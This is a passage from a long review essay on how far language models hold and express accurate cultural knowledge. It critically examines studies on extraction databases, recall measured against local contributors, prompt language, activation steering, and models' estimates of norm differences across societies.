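$$\max(0,\; s + c - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(s, c).$$

For China in English, this gives 68% to 81%, which is fairly good. For England it gives 37% to 40%, and for Egypt in Arabic 0% to 13%.

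Tonga and colleagues conclude that the English versions were, on average, more correct, more specific and more coherent. The table supports this for correctness and, except in Indonesia, for specificity. But the English advantage in coherence depends on including England, which has only an English version. For the other four countries, coherence averaged 70.4% in English and 71.9% in the local languages.

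The coherence scores are also hard to compare across countries. The 50 English chains about Egypt contained 393 statements, or about eight each, and 89.2% of them were correct. If the errors were scattered at random, only about 40% of the chains would be error-free, since $0.892^8 \approx 0.40$. Yet the annotators judged 96.1% of the chains coherent. The annotators for Japan judged only 42.9% of the English chains coherent, even though the statements were about as accurate. The errors may have been concentrated in a few of the Egyptian chains, but it seems more likely that the two pairs of annotators had different standards.

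The three questions don't measure how many people do what a statement describes. If 5% of Indonesians bought porridge from a cart in the morning, the porridge chain could still get "yes" for correctness, specificity and coherence, because people who hear the cart and want porridge do go out and buy it. The wording makes the statements even harder to test against behaviour. Tonga and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often used phrases such as "might" and "will likely", and a statement that someone *might* do something is true if anyone does it.

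They also checked for stereotypes in a sample of only 30 statements per version about weddings and deaths. Two native speakers per country found none in the samples about China in either language or in the English sample about Egypt. For Japan, they flagged 20% of the judgments in Japanese and 8.3% in English. Tonga and colleagues recommend larger checks.

### Do the chains help smaller models?

If the database contains real knowledge, giving it to a weaker model should improve that model's answers. Tonga and colleagues tried this with 12 models of up to nine billion parameters on two human-written tests. IndoCulture covers 11 Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture covers 13 Arab countries. In both, the model chooses the right ending for a situation from three options. For each question, a program added either five relevant statements or one relevant chain from the database to the prompt.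 The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture, English prompts | IndoCulture, Indonesian prompts | ArabCulture, English prompts | ArabCulture, Arabic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango statements | +0.6 | +1.0 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| English statements | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| English chains | +0.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Local-language statements | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
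| Local-language chains | +1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The gains on IndoCulture are small, and most kinds of added material made the models worse on ArabCulture. One reason may be that the database covers only one of ArabCulture's 13 countries, Egypt. Another is that half the models scored within two points of random guessing on ArabCulture without the added material, so they may have been too weak to use it.

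The averages also hide large differences between models. With English prompts and Arabic statements, Qwen2.5-7B's score on ArabCulture rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while the post-trained Gemma2-9B's fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Anyone using the database this way would need to test it on their own model first.

In the abstract of the version published in March 2026, Tonga and colleagues attribute the largest gains to English chains, but the multiple-choice results don't support this. With English prompts, local-language chains helped most on IndoCulture, and local-language statements were the only addition that raised the average on ArabCulture. With Indonesian prompts, English material did better, but the English statements helped most, not the chains. When the models wrote the ending themselves in response to English prompts, local-language material again brought their answers closest to the reference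 answers.

The claim fits the last experiment better. Three of the models wrote five-sentence stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, and two annotators per country scored how accurately each story reflected local customs and values. In English, adding a chain raised the score for all nine combinations of model and country, and the average rose from 6.7 out of 10 to 7.9. Mango's statements raised the average only to 7.0. The results in local languages were mixed. Llama 3.1 8B's Indonesian stories improved from 4.7 to 6.3, but its Arabic ones didn't improve.

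This is decent evidence that the chains contain something useful to a writer, which supports the modest claim. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate records, because a breakfast can be believable in a story even if most people don't eat it. Tonga and colleagues themselves warn against treating the material as a formal dataset. They also advise against putting it into products without weighing the risks, including stereotypes, and note that their results depend on how the prompts are worded.

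### What a model leaves out

The annotators in these studies mostly judged statements that a model had volunteered. That measures precision, the share of the entries that are right, but not recall, the share of what there is to know that the database contains:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true entries}}{\text{all entries}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true entries}}{\text{all true statements about the culture}}.$$

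Suppose a model lists 20 Javanese wedding customs and a Javanese annotator approves 19 of them, giving a precision of 95%. If there are 200 such customs, the model's recall is under 10%, but a reader couldn't tell this from the list. A historian who finds no mention of a custom in a well-documented archive can sometimes infer that it was rare, but making the same inference from a model's output would be very risky.

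*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes a general method for extracting facts from a model. It treats the results as only a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model, since a different prompt might extract more.

Even the same prompts can produce different databases. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran an extraction from GPT-4.1-mini ten times each on ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index, with the model's randomness set to its minimum. The databases were similar in size, but their contents varied. Of all the names found in two runs on the same subject, the average share that appeared in both was 33% for Babylon, 41% for the comedy and 51% for the stock index. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", but even when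 close matches counted, only 58% to 69% of names had a counterpart in the other run.

Giordano and Razniewski found that well-known names came up more consistently than obscure ones, and that combining several runs made the results more stable. If well-known customs also come up more consistently, a single extraction will be least reliable for the local practices that are hardest to look up elsewhere. But Giordano and Razniewski studied encyclopedic facts, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with customs.

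Running an extraction for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Giordano and Razniewski used Llama 4 Scout, it was still producing names related to Babylon after 96 hours. By then it had produced 440,000, most of them apparently made up, compared with about 1,700 from GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy can also suffer in very large extractions from stronger models. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) examined 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 and found them considerably less accurate than the model's scores on earlier tests had suggested. Those tests cover facts chosen in advance, whereas a long extraction eventually reaches subjects on which the model has little stored knowledge.

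### Asking local people what is missing

To find omissions, researchers need a source other than the model. In *Culture Cartography*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) designed a method in which local people and a model build a record together. They recruited 19 people in Indonesia and nine in Nigeria through Upwork, a website for freelance workers.

A session begins with a topic such as gifts. The model, GPT-3.5, generates up to five questions and then up to five answers to each. It also estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and the program highlights any answer with an estimate of 0.4 or less. The local contributor can change, delete or replace anything, and the model bases its next suggestions on the edited version. In one example, the model generates a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia. A Muslim contributor from Java changes it to one about Javanese gifts at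 Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The answers then include new banknotes that older people give to children in envelopes.

Ziems and colleagues first had the contributors score more than 5,000 of the model's answers from 0 to 3. The answers averaged 2.5 for Indonesia and 2.6 for Nigeria, and over 90% were at least passable. The researchers liken these scores to precision, and even GPT-3.5 did well on them.

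They then measured recall against three sets of reference answers. The first contained the model's best answers to fixed questions. In the second, contributors added their own answers to the same questions. The third contained the answers people wrote when they could also change the questions. They asked seven models for 100 examples per question, and GPT-4o judged whether each reference answer appeared among them. The table shows the share of reference answers that four of the models produced.

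| Model | Country | Model's own answers | Local answers, fixed questions | Local answers, free questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Indonesia | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Nigeria | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Indonesia | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Nigeria | 86% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Indonesia | 85% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nigeria | 76% | 75% | 68% |
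| Mixtral-8x22B | Indonesia | 79% | 43% | 37% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Nigeria | 71% | 61% | 61% |

A researcher who relied only on DeepSeek R1's own answers would have concluded that they were almost complete. But local people gave answers that the model had not produced even in 100 attempts per question. One was baseprah, a communal meal in Borneo where people of different social rank eat together. Most users ask a question once and get a handful of examples, so they would see far fewer of the local answers than these scores suggest.

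With web search, GPT-4o's recall of the free answers fell from 70% to 55% for Nigeria and from 66% to 62% for Indonesia, though the Indonesian drop could be chance. Ziems and colleagues suspect that search results bias the model towards the best-known customs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recall more. By an optimistic estimate, GPT-4.5, the largest model available at the time, would have reached 84% for Nigeria and 90% for Indonesia.

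DeepSeek R1's 82% for Nigeria doesn't measure how much of Nigerian culture the model has stored, because the contributors' answers aren't a random sample of customs. Contributors received a bonus for larger changes, and the instructions encouraged them to think of local things that an AI wouldn't know, so their answers are harder than a random sample would be. On the other hand, the topics started from a model's suggestions, and everyone who took part had internet access and could communicate in English. People without either might have named other things that the models miss.

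The answers seem useful beyond this test. After further training on them, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 56.0% to 62.5% on *BLEnD*'s questions about Nigeria and from 66.5% to 73.6% on those about Indonesia. A 19-point gain on a different test is weaker evidence because that test had only 26 questions about Indonesia.

The method doesn't show how common a custom is. Most of the ethnic groups had only one contributor, so some answers may describe the habits of a single family. But Ziems and colleagues recorded each contributor's town and ethnic group, so a researcher who doubts an answer knows where to check it.

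## Knowledge a model holds but does not show

When Ziems and colleagues asked models for examples of Indonesian and Nigerian customs, the models never produced some that local people had named, even in 100 attempts per question. The models may not have learned about those customs, or they may have learned about them but not produced them in reply to that question. Premise 2 holds only if such hidden knowledge is uncommon. One way to look for it is to ask the same question differently, most simply in another language, and see whether the answer improves.

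### English or the local language

Studies disagree about whether models do better when prompted in English or in the local language. On the extended version of *BLEnD*, GPT-4.1 did better in the local language for some places, such as Japan, and better in English for others, such as Morocco. On *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, there was almost no difference on average across seven countries. Local-language prompts did slightly better for Spain, France and Germany, and English ones did slightly better for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating the questions from their original languages into English lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. But English prompts did better in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict emotional responses that differ between cultures. In *Large language models underestimate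 and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), local-language prompts helped modestly but didn't consistently make models' estimates of the differences between societies more accurate.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, think such results conflict because a raw score mixes how well a model handles a language with how easily that language brings out what the model has learned about a place. A model could have learned a lot about Nepal from Nepali text and still score higher in English because it reads English much better.

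To separate the two, they used two sets of multiple-choice questions for each of 13 languages. The general questions, which need no local knowledge, came from an academic test called Global-MMLU. The local questions came from regional tests and did need it. About 80 models answered both sets in English and in the local language. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

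$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, which they assume is the same in both languages, and $\theta$ is the model's ability. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Each model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language, and these give three gaps:

- *GlobalGap* is ability on general questions in the local language minus ability on them in English.
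- *LocalGap* is the same difference for local questions.
- *KnowledgeGap* is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

For Telugu and Nepali, the average GlobalGap was −1.22 and the average LocalGap was −0.27, so the KnowledgeGap was −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model had a 50% chance of correctly answering each of two questions in English, one general and one local, its chances in Telugu or Nepali would be 23% for the general question and 43% for the local one. If weak language skills were the whole explanation and affected both questions equally, both chances would be 23%.

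| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

(Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

In the main results, every model did better on the general questions in English than in any of the local languages. Models often did better in English on the local questions too, but by less, and the KnowledgeGap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had some of the smallest language penalties, and in most languages they did better on local questions in the local language even before any subtraction. Models also had a larger advantage in the language of the place they came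 from. On local questions about China, for example, Chinese models had an average LocalGap of 1.07, compared with 0.28 for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often weak command of the language rather than missing knowledge.

### What the subtraction assumes

Translation is the main problem with this inference, because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions were originally in English, and Global-MMLU supplies them in other languages. The local questions were originally in the local language, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, English has an unfair advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the local questions. Subtraction adds these two errors together rather than cancelling them. A loss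 of about 0.48 in each direction would produce the whole KnowledgeGap for Telugu and Nepali.

Native speakers checked the English versions, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those rated as good. But a faithful translation can still remove a clue. A festival's name in Telugu script matches the Telugu pages that a model trained on, while its English spelling may match very little. Some of the original questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would favour the original language in both sets. The 8-point drop in *CulturALL* equals about 0.34 on this scale. That drop may include a real advantage for the native language, but it suggests that translation could lower scores enough to matter. A good control would be to add general questions written in Telugu and then translated into English.

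The subtraction also assumes that the language penalty is the same size for both kinds of question. In an invented example, a model knows 80% of the general answers and 30% of the local ones in English, and guesses among four options on the rest. In Telugu, it can produce only half as many of each. Its scores fall from 85% to 55% on the general questions and from 47.5% to about 36% on the local ones. On the ability scale, these are drops of 1.53 and 0.46, which give a KnowledgeGap of 1.07 in favour of Telugu, even though asking in Telugu brought out no extra local knowledge. A positive KnowledgeGap can therefore arise from the arithmetic alone if the local questions are harder for the model to begin with.

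Exam questions are also a poor measure of what people do, because the checkers counted a question as local if it required knowledge of a place's history, geography, laws or literature, not only its customs. A model may well recall a Nepali law more easily in Nepali, because the law is written in Nepali. But the best description of an ordinary Nepali breakfast might be in an English travel guide, so English could be the better language for asking about everyday habits. Some of the local sets were also small, with 73 questions for Japanese, 75 for Polish and 129 for Telugu.

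Low scores in a local language probably understate what models have learned, particularly for languages they handle badly. Estimates of the size of the KnowledgeGap are much less reliable.

Even if local languages do have a hidden advantage, English often does better, partly because models have a weak command of the other language. Who writes in English may also matter. *XL-SafetyBench* suggests that a disproportionate amount of detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic area studies, is in English. Text for outsiders also tends to spell out what is distinctive about a place. This could help explain why, in Tonga and colleagues' database, GPT-4o's statements about Egypt were specific to the country far more often in English than in Arabic.

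### Telling the model which country is meant

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. The gap is how much better a model does when the prompt names the country than when the language is the only hint.

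Researchers tested seven models, all now old, on questions with two options, one American and one local. One type of question asked which of two names was more common "here". The explicit version was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The implicit version was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and didn't mention a country. The gap between results on the two versions was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 for the model Aya-8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps (22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B). Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap.

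In this comparison, the explicit version both names the country and is in English, so some of the 68 points may reflect Aya-8B's poor Bengali. A model also shouldn't necessarily infer a country from a language, since someone who writes in French may live in Dakar. Without any context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which seems reasonable when "here" could be anywhere.

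Stronger evidence that the knowledge is present comes from changing a model's activations directly. Veselovsky and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They averaged the activations at one layer for each version and took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

They added this difference $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations $h$ while it answered a question that named no country. The prompt contained no new facts, so any improvement had to come from information already in the model. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

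| Questions | No country named | Activations changed | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by another model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, written by people | 75% | 77% | 86% |

A difference calculated only from questions about names also raised the score for cities, to 67%, so the change isn't tied to one subject. However, it helped much less on the two sets of general cultural questions, which are closer to everyday practice. Because there were only two options, the model might have learned only to avoid the American answer. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with options from several cultures and found a similar improvement. Culturescope's results also suggest that models hold knowledge they don't show, since the words it decoded from activations helped models answer *BLEnD*'s questions.

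Naming the country in the prompt worked better than changing the activations on all four sets, and anyone can do it. But in short stories, it made each model's output more uniform, though only very slightly for GPT-4o, and another language model used as a judge rated the stories as more stereotypical. Gemma 2 9B's stories were more varied with changed activations than when the prompt named the country. So a researcher who writes "in Turkey" in every prompt will probably get more of what the model has learned about Turkey, but also more clichés.

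### Right in a quiz, wrong in a story

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared the stories models write about India with their answers to questions about it. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 540 stories set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages, in English and 13 Indian languages. Each of 108 annotators read five stories set in a place they knew well and marked anything that misrepresented it.

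The annotators found problems in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. In one story, the food at a wedding includes pakhala, a fermented rice dish from eastern India that the annotator said people don't usually serve at wedding feasts. Other problems included clichés, unlikely events and oversimplification.

The 88% figure makes the stories sound worse than they were, because it includes spelling mistakes, bad grammar and holes in the plot. Language errors were the most common problem in the Indian languages. English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories contained about 87 references to culture-specific things such as foods, clothes and rituals, and annotators objected to only 4.5% of them. Each story also had only one annotator, and another person from the same town might have disagreed. The prompts may also have encouraged exaggeration.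 One asked for a story about a tourist who visits a family and learns from their unfamiliar traditions.

A model can also avoid errors by being vague. Llama 3.3 70B's stories had the fewest problems per story but also the fewest cultural references, about half as many as Gemini's. Counting only mistakes would give the model a better score for including little about India.

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions. The pakhala passage became a question about which of three dishes people don't typically serve at wedding feasts. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked and corrected them. The six models answered an average of 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in the Indian languages. They did about as well on questions from their own stories, averaging 76% in English. Bhagat and colleagues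 conclude that missing knowledge can't explain most of the misrepresentations, and that models often fail to apply what they have stored.

That is probably right for many of the errors, but the quiz makes things easier for a model in several ways. A question about which dish doesn't belong at a wedding reveals that one of them doesn't. In *JuICE*, where nothing pointed to the errors, every model missed more than half of those that people had found. Of the 568 English questions in *TALES*, 245 were multiple choice or true-or-false, so a model could get perhaps 15% to 20% of all the English questions right by guessing. Some questions, such as which of two sentences contains a cliché, barely test knowledge of India. Even so, the models got almost a quarter of the English questions wrong, and about two fifths of those in Indian languages. Ignorance could easily account for a large minority of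 the errors.

The gap between holding a fact and using it also appears in a much simpler task. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use the right units for the user. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The prompt told the model to answer in line with the user's culture, but not to first work out where the user came from.

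When Miao and colleagues asked directly for the user's country, the best models in each family identified it about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When instructed to infer the country before answering, the larger models closed most of the gap. They evidently had both pieces of information, the country and its units, but often didn't combine them without that instruction.

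Llama 3.2 11B was an exception because it did badly on units even when the user stated their country, so it may not have learned the connection between countries and units. The other models were fairly small or built for speed, and the strongest was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Units are easier than customs because each country in the test has one official answer. A model that doesn't connect Fnac with Celsius seems unlikely to adjust its advice about dinner invitations to the user's country, but the study didn't test that.

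### What models mention when no country is named

When the conversation contained no clues, the models in that study usually said they couldn't tell where the user was from. If they did guess, they most often chose the United States. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied such defaults on a larger scale in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They wrote 1,320 questions, known as CROQ, on subjects from food to politics. Each question had a placeholder instead of a country, as in "What traditional dances exist in region/place?", followed by an instruction to be brief and choose the place. Eight models answered in 24 languages, and another model recorded which countries the answers mentioned.

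Models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini, and from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. This fits the finding that the language of a question can bring out local material, though the high share in Assamese may also mean that models can produce little else in that language.

Among other countries, Japan ranked first or tied for first for six of the eight models, and the United States ranked first for the other two. In English, Japan got 2,893 mentions in 10,560 answers, nearly as many as all the countries where English is an official language combined. Its lead came mainly from languages with a lot of text online, such as English, Chinese and Russian. The United States was ahead of Japan in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and several other languages with less online text.

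To find out when this preference develops, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training, in English only. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is country $k$'s share of the mentions and $K$ is the number of countries. If every country got the same share, the score would be 1. It fell after post-training in seven of the eight models, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the models actually named more countries than before, but their answers were more concentrated on a few favourites, especially Japan and the United States.

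The OLMo models show more precisely where the change happens, because their developers released versions from each stage of training. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and 0.64 at the end of post-training. The example answers may be largely responsible for the drop, although Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't examine them. If so, a model could retain a fairly wide range of cultural knowledge from pretraining but show a narrower part of it as an assistant.

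An instruction to choose a place is a request for an example, and Japan is a good one because its customs are famous and well documented. Its prominence in the results therefore doesn't suggest that models treat Japanese customs as normal for everyone.

When a question doesn't specify a country, language models often give the American answer, even in languages other than English. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 12 languages. Its questions named no country but had answers that depend on one, such as the emergency telephone number or the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer. Some of these answers are also right locally. In Indonesia, for example, the drinking age in the dataset is 21, as in the United States. Such coincidences would produce an expected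 26%, which leaves an excess of 24 percentage points.

Models completely replaced the local answer in only 6.5% of responses. In another 17.5%, they gave the right local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. As in the CROQ study, the skew grew after post-training. Mor-Lan and colleagues think this is because post-trained models list several possibilities to be helpful, and the United States tends to be one of them.

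When the test was repeated with the country named in the prompt, more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the American answer. A model that had never learned the local fact might also default to the American answer, so these mistakes don't show that the models had stored the local fact.

### When a wrong answer means ignorance

A wrong answer can therefore come from a language the model handles badly, a prompt that doesn't name the country, a task that doesn't lead it to use what it has learned, or a habit from post-training. The model may also never have learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often wrong answers come from missing knowledge ("empty shelves") and how often they come from knowledge the model can't reach ("lost keys").

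They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played their first gig. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to that fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They also asked four questions without the text, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played there), and had the model answer each one eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, then

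$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one task with the text,}$$
$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four questions without it.}$$

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They didn't count as knowing 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately, but this fell to 11% or 12% when they could reason first. Reasoning helped far more with facts a model had stored than with facts it hadn't, which suggests that it mostly helps the model find information rather than just guess better.

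Obscure facts were nearly always stored but were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. When it had to answer immediately, it recalled 63% of the obscure facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. If customs behave similarly, a model's first answer about a small community may leave out a good deal of what it has stored.

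However, hidden knowledge looks common partly because of how the test is scored. A fact counts as stored after one success, but a single failure on any of the four questions stops it from counting as known. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in pretraining. Many everyday practices never reach the training text, so the share of facts that models have not stored must be higher for customs. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with customs, although anthropologists' descriptions would provide suitable passages.

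The study of Igbo culture is the best example here of what looks like real ignorance. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% entirely in Igbo, so it clearly had a problem with the language. But that can't explain why the models' written explanations were poor in English. The linguist judged that, across all eight models, 93% of the English explanations were mainly invention and only 4% were correct. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned Igbo culture in any language. Some knowledge may have gone undetected, because the linguist was strict and the study didn't give the models passages to complete. Even so, ignorance explains these results much better than it explains a model that answers "orange" in Japanese and "green" when the question mentions Japan.

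Before concluding that a model lacks a piece of cultural knowledge, a researcher should name the place in the question, ask in both English and the local language, let the model reason, and ask several times. If the answers are still wrong, it is fairly likely that the model lacks the knowledge. If only one version of the question gets a correct answer, the researcher has to rule out a lucky guess, because a model given enough attempts will eventually be right about something it hasn't learned.

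These checks help estimate how much a model holds, but they don't help much with using it as a record. In every study, the researchers could recognise hidden knowledge because they already had the right answer. Someone trying to find out what people in Andalusia eat for breakfast doesn't have that answer, so if the model gives "churros" in English and "toast" in Spanish, one may well be right, but that person can't tell which.

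## How well models estimate differences between societies

Premise 3 also requires a model to correctly estimate differences between societies, such as the gap between Spanish and Norwegian dinner times. A model can be wrong about the size of these differences, about how the societies rank, or both.

Suppose a survey asks people in $n$ societies how appropriate it is to telephone a family at ten at night, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average rating in society $i$ is $s_i$, and the model's estimate of it is $m_i$. The compression ratio compares how widely the two sets of figures spread:

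$$C = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(m_1, \dots, m_n)}{\mathrm{SD}(s_1, \dots, s_n)},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes the societies look too alike. The correlation across societies, $r$, measures whether the model's estimates are higher where the survey's ratings are higher. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if the model has everything back to front.

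The table applies both measures to three invented societies.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1 | −1 |
| Model 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but estimates the difference between A and C as 0.4 points when it is actually two. Model 2's estimates have the right spread but rank the societies in the wrong order. Model 3 gets both the order and the spread right, yet all its estimates are one point too high, so errors in the overall level need a separate measure.

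### A survey of 150 everyday situations

These measures require people in many societies to have answered the same specific questions. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports such a survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as talking, crying, flirting or arguing, with one of ten situations, such as a bus, a library, a funeral or a job interview. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios, and a typical society's average for a scenario is based on about 54 ratings.

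Societies mostly agreed on which behaviours were more acceptable, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the variation between societies as relatively small. A model could therefore give plausible answers about almost any country just from the norms that nearly everyone shares.

### What four models estimated

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, three of the same researchers, compared models' estimates with the survey results. They asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give each scenario, and repeated every question five times. The results led them to predict that models understate the differences between societies, and that they place societies more accurately when people find a behaviour vulgar. The researchers registered both predictions publicly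 before testing three more models, and both held for all three.

| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the scenarios. The last column shows how well the model's estimates for the 150 scenarios track the survey's within each society. The models ranked behaviours within a country well but ranked countries on a given behaviour poorly. Depending on the model, the correlation across societies was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios.

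Random error in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found compression ratios of 0.47 to 0.54. When they also corrected for inconsistency in the models' repeated answers, they found correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. Within a society, the models exaggerated the differences between behaviours, with estimates for different scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the survey's. A general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale therefore doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies.

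Results from a single country can therefore be misleading. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 scenarios and 555 participants from the United States. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8% of participants. This comparison favoured the models, because they were asked to estimate the average while participants gave their own ratings. Models did less well in a similar comparison across the 90 societies. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82% of a society's respondents, while GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%, and than only 2% in one society.

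### Why doubling the differences wouldn't help

If the models' differences are about half the real size, it is tempting to double them. But this would make the estimates worse, because the models so often have the wrong societies at the top and bottom. Leaving aside errors in the overall level, let $E$ be a model's average squared error for one scenario, and $E_0$ the error from giving every society the same rating. Then

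$$\frac{E}{E_0} = 1 + C^2 - 2Cr.$$

This is 0.98 for GPT-5's average figures, $C = 0.49$ and $r = 0.27$. In a scenario with those figures, GPT-5's estimates would be barely more accurate than assuming that all 90 societies were identical. The other three models' averages give between 0.91 and 1.00. Doubling the differences GPT-5 estimates between societies would raise its result to 1.43.

The error is smallest when $C$ equals $r$, so a forecaster with no more information than GPT-5 should estimate even smaller differences between the societies than GPT-5 did. Sensible caution produces some compression, and the low correlations are the more serious problem.

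This simple average is a little unfair to the models, because it gives scenarios on which societies hardly differ as much weight as those on which they differ a lot, where the models tended to do better. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also pooled the differences for a subset of 16 societies and 30 scenarios. For every point by which a society departed from the rest in the survey, the models' estimates departed in the same direction by 0.28 to 0.45 points on average. The estimates are therefore useful, but they understate the differences by more than half on average.

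### Kissing is easier than talking

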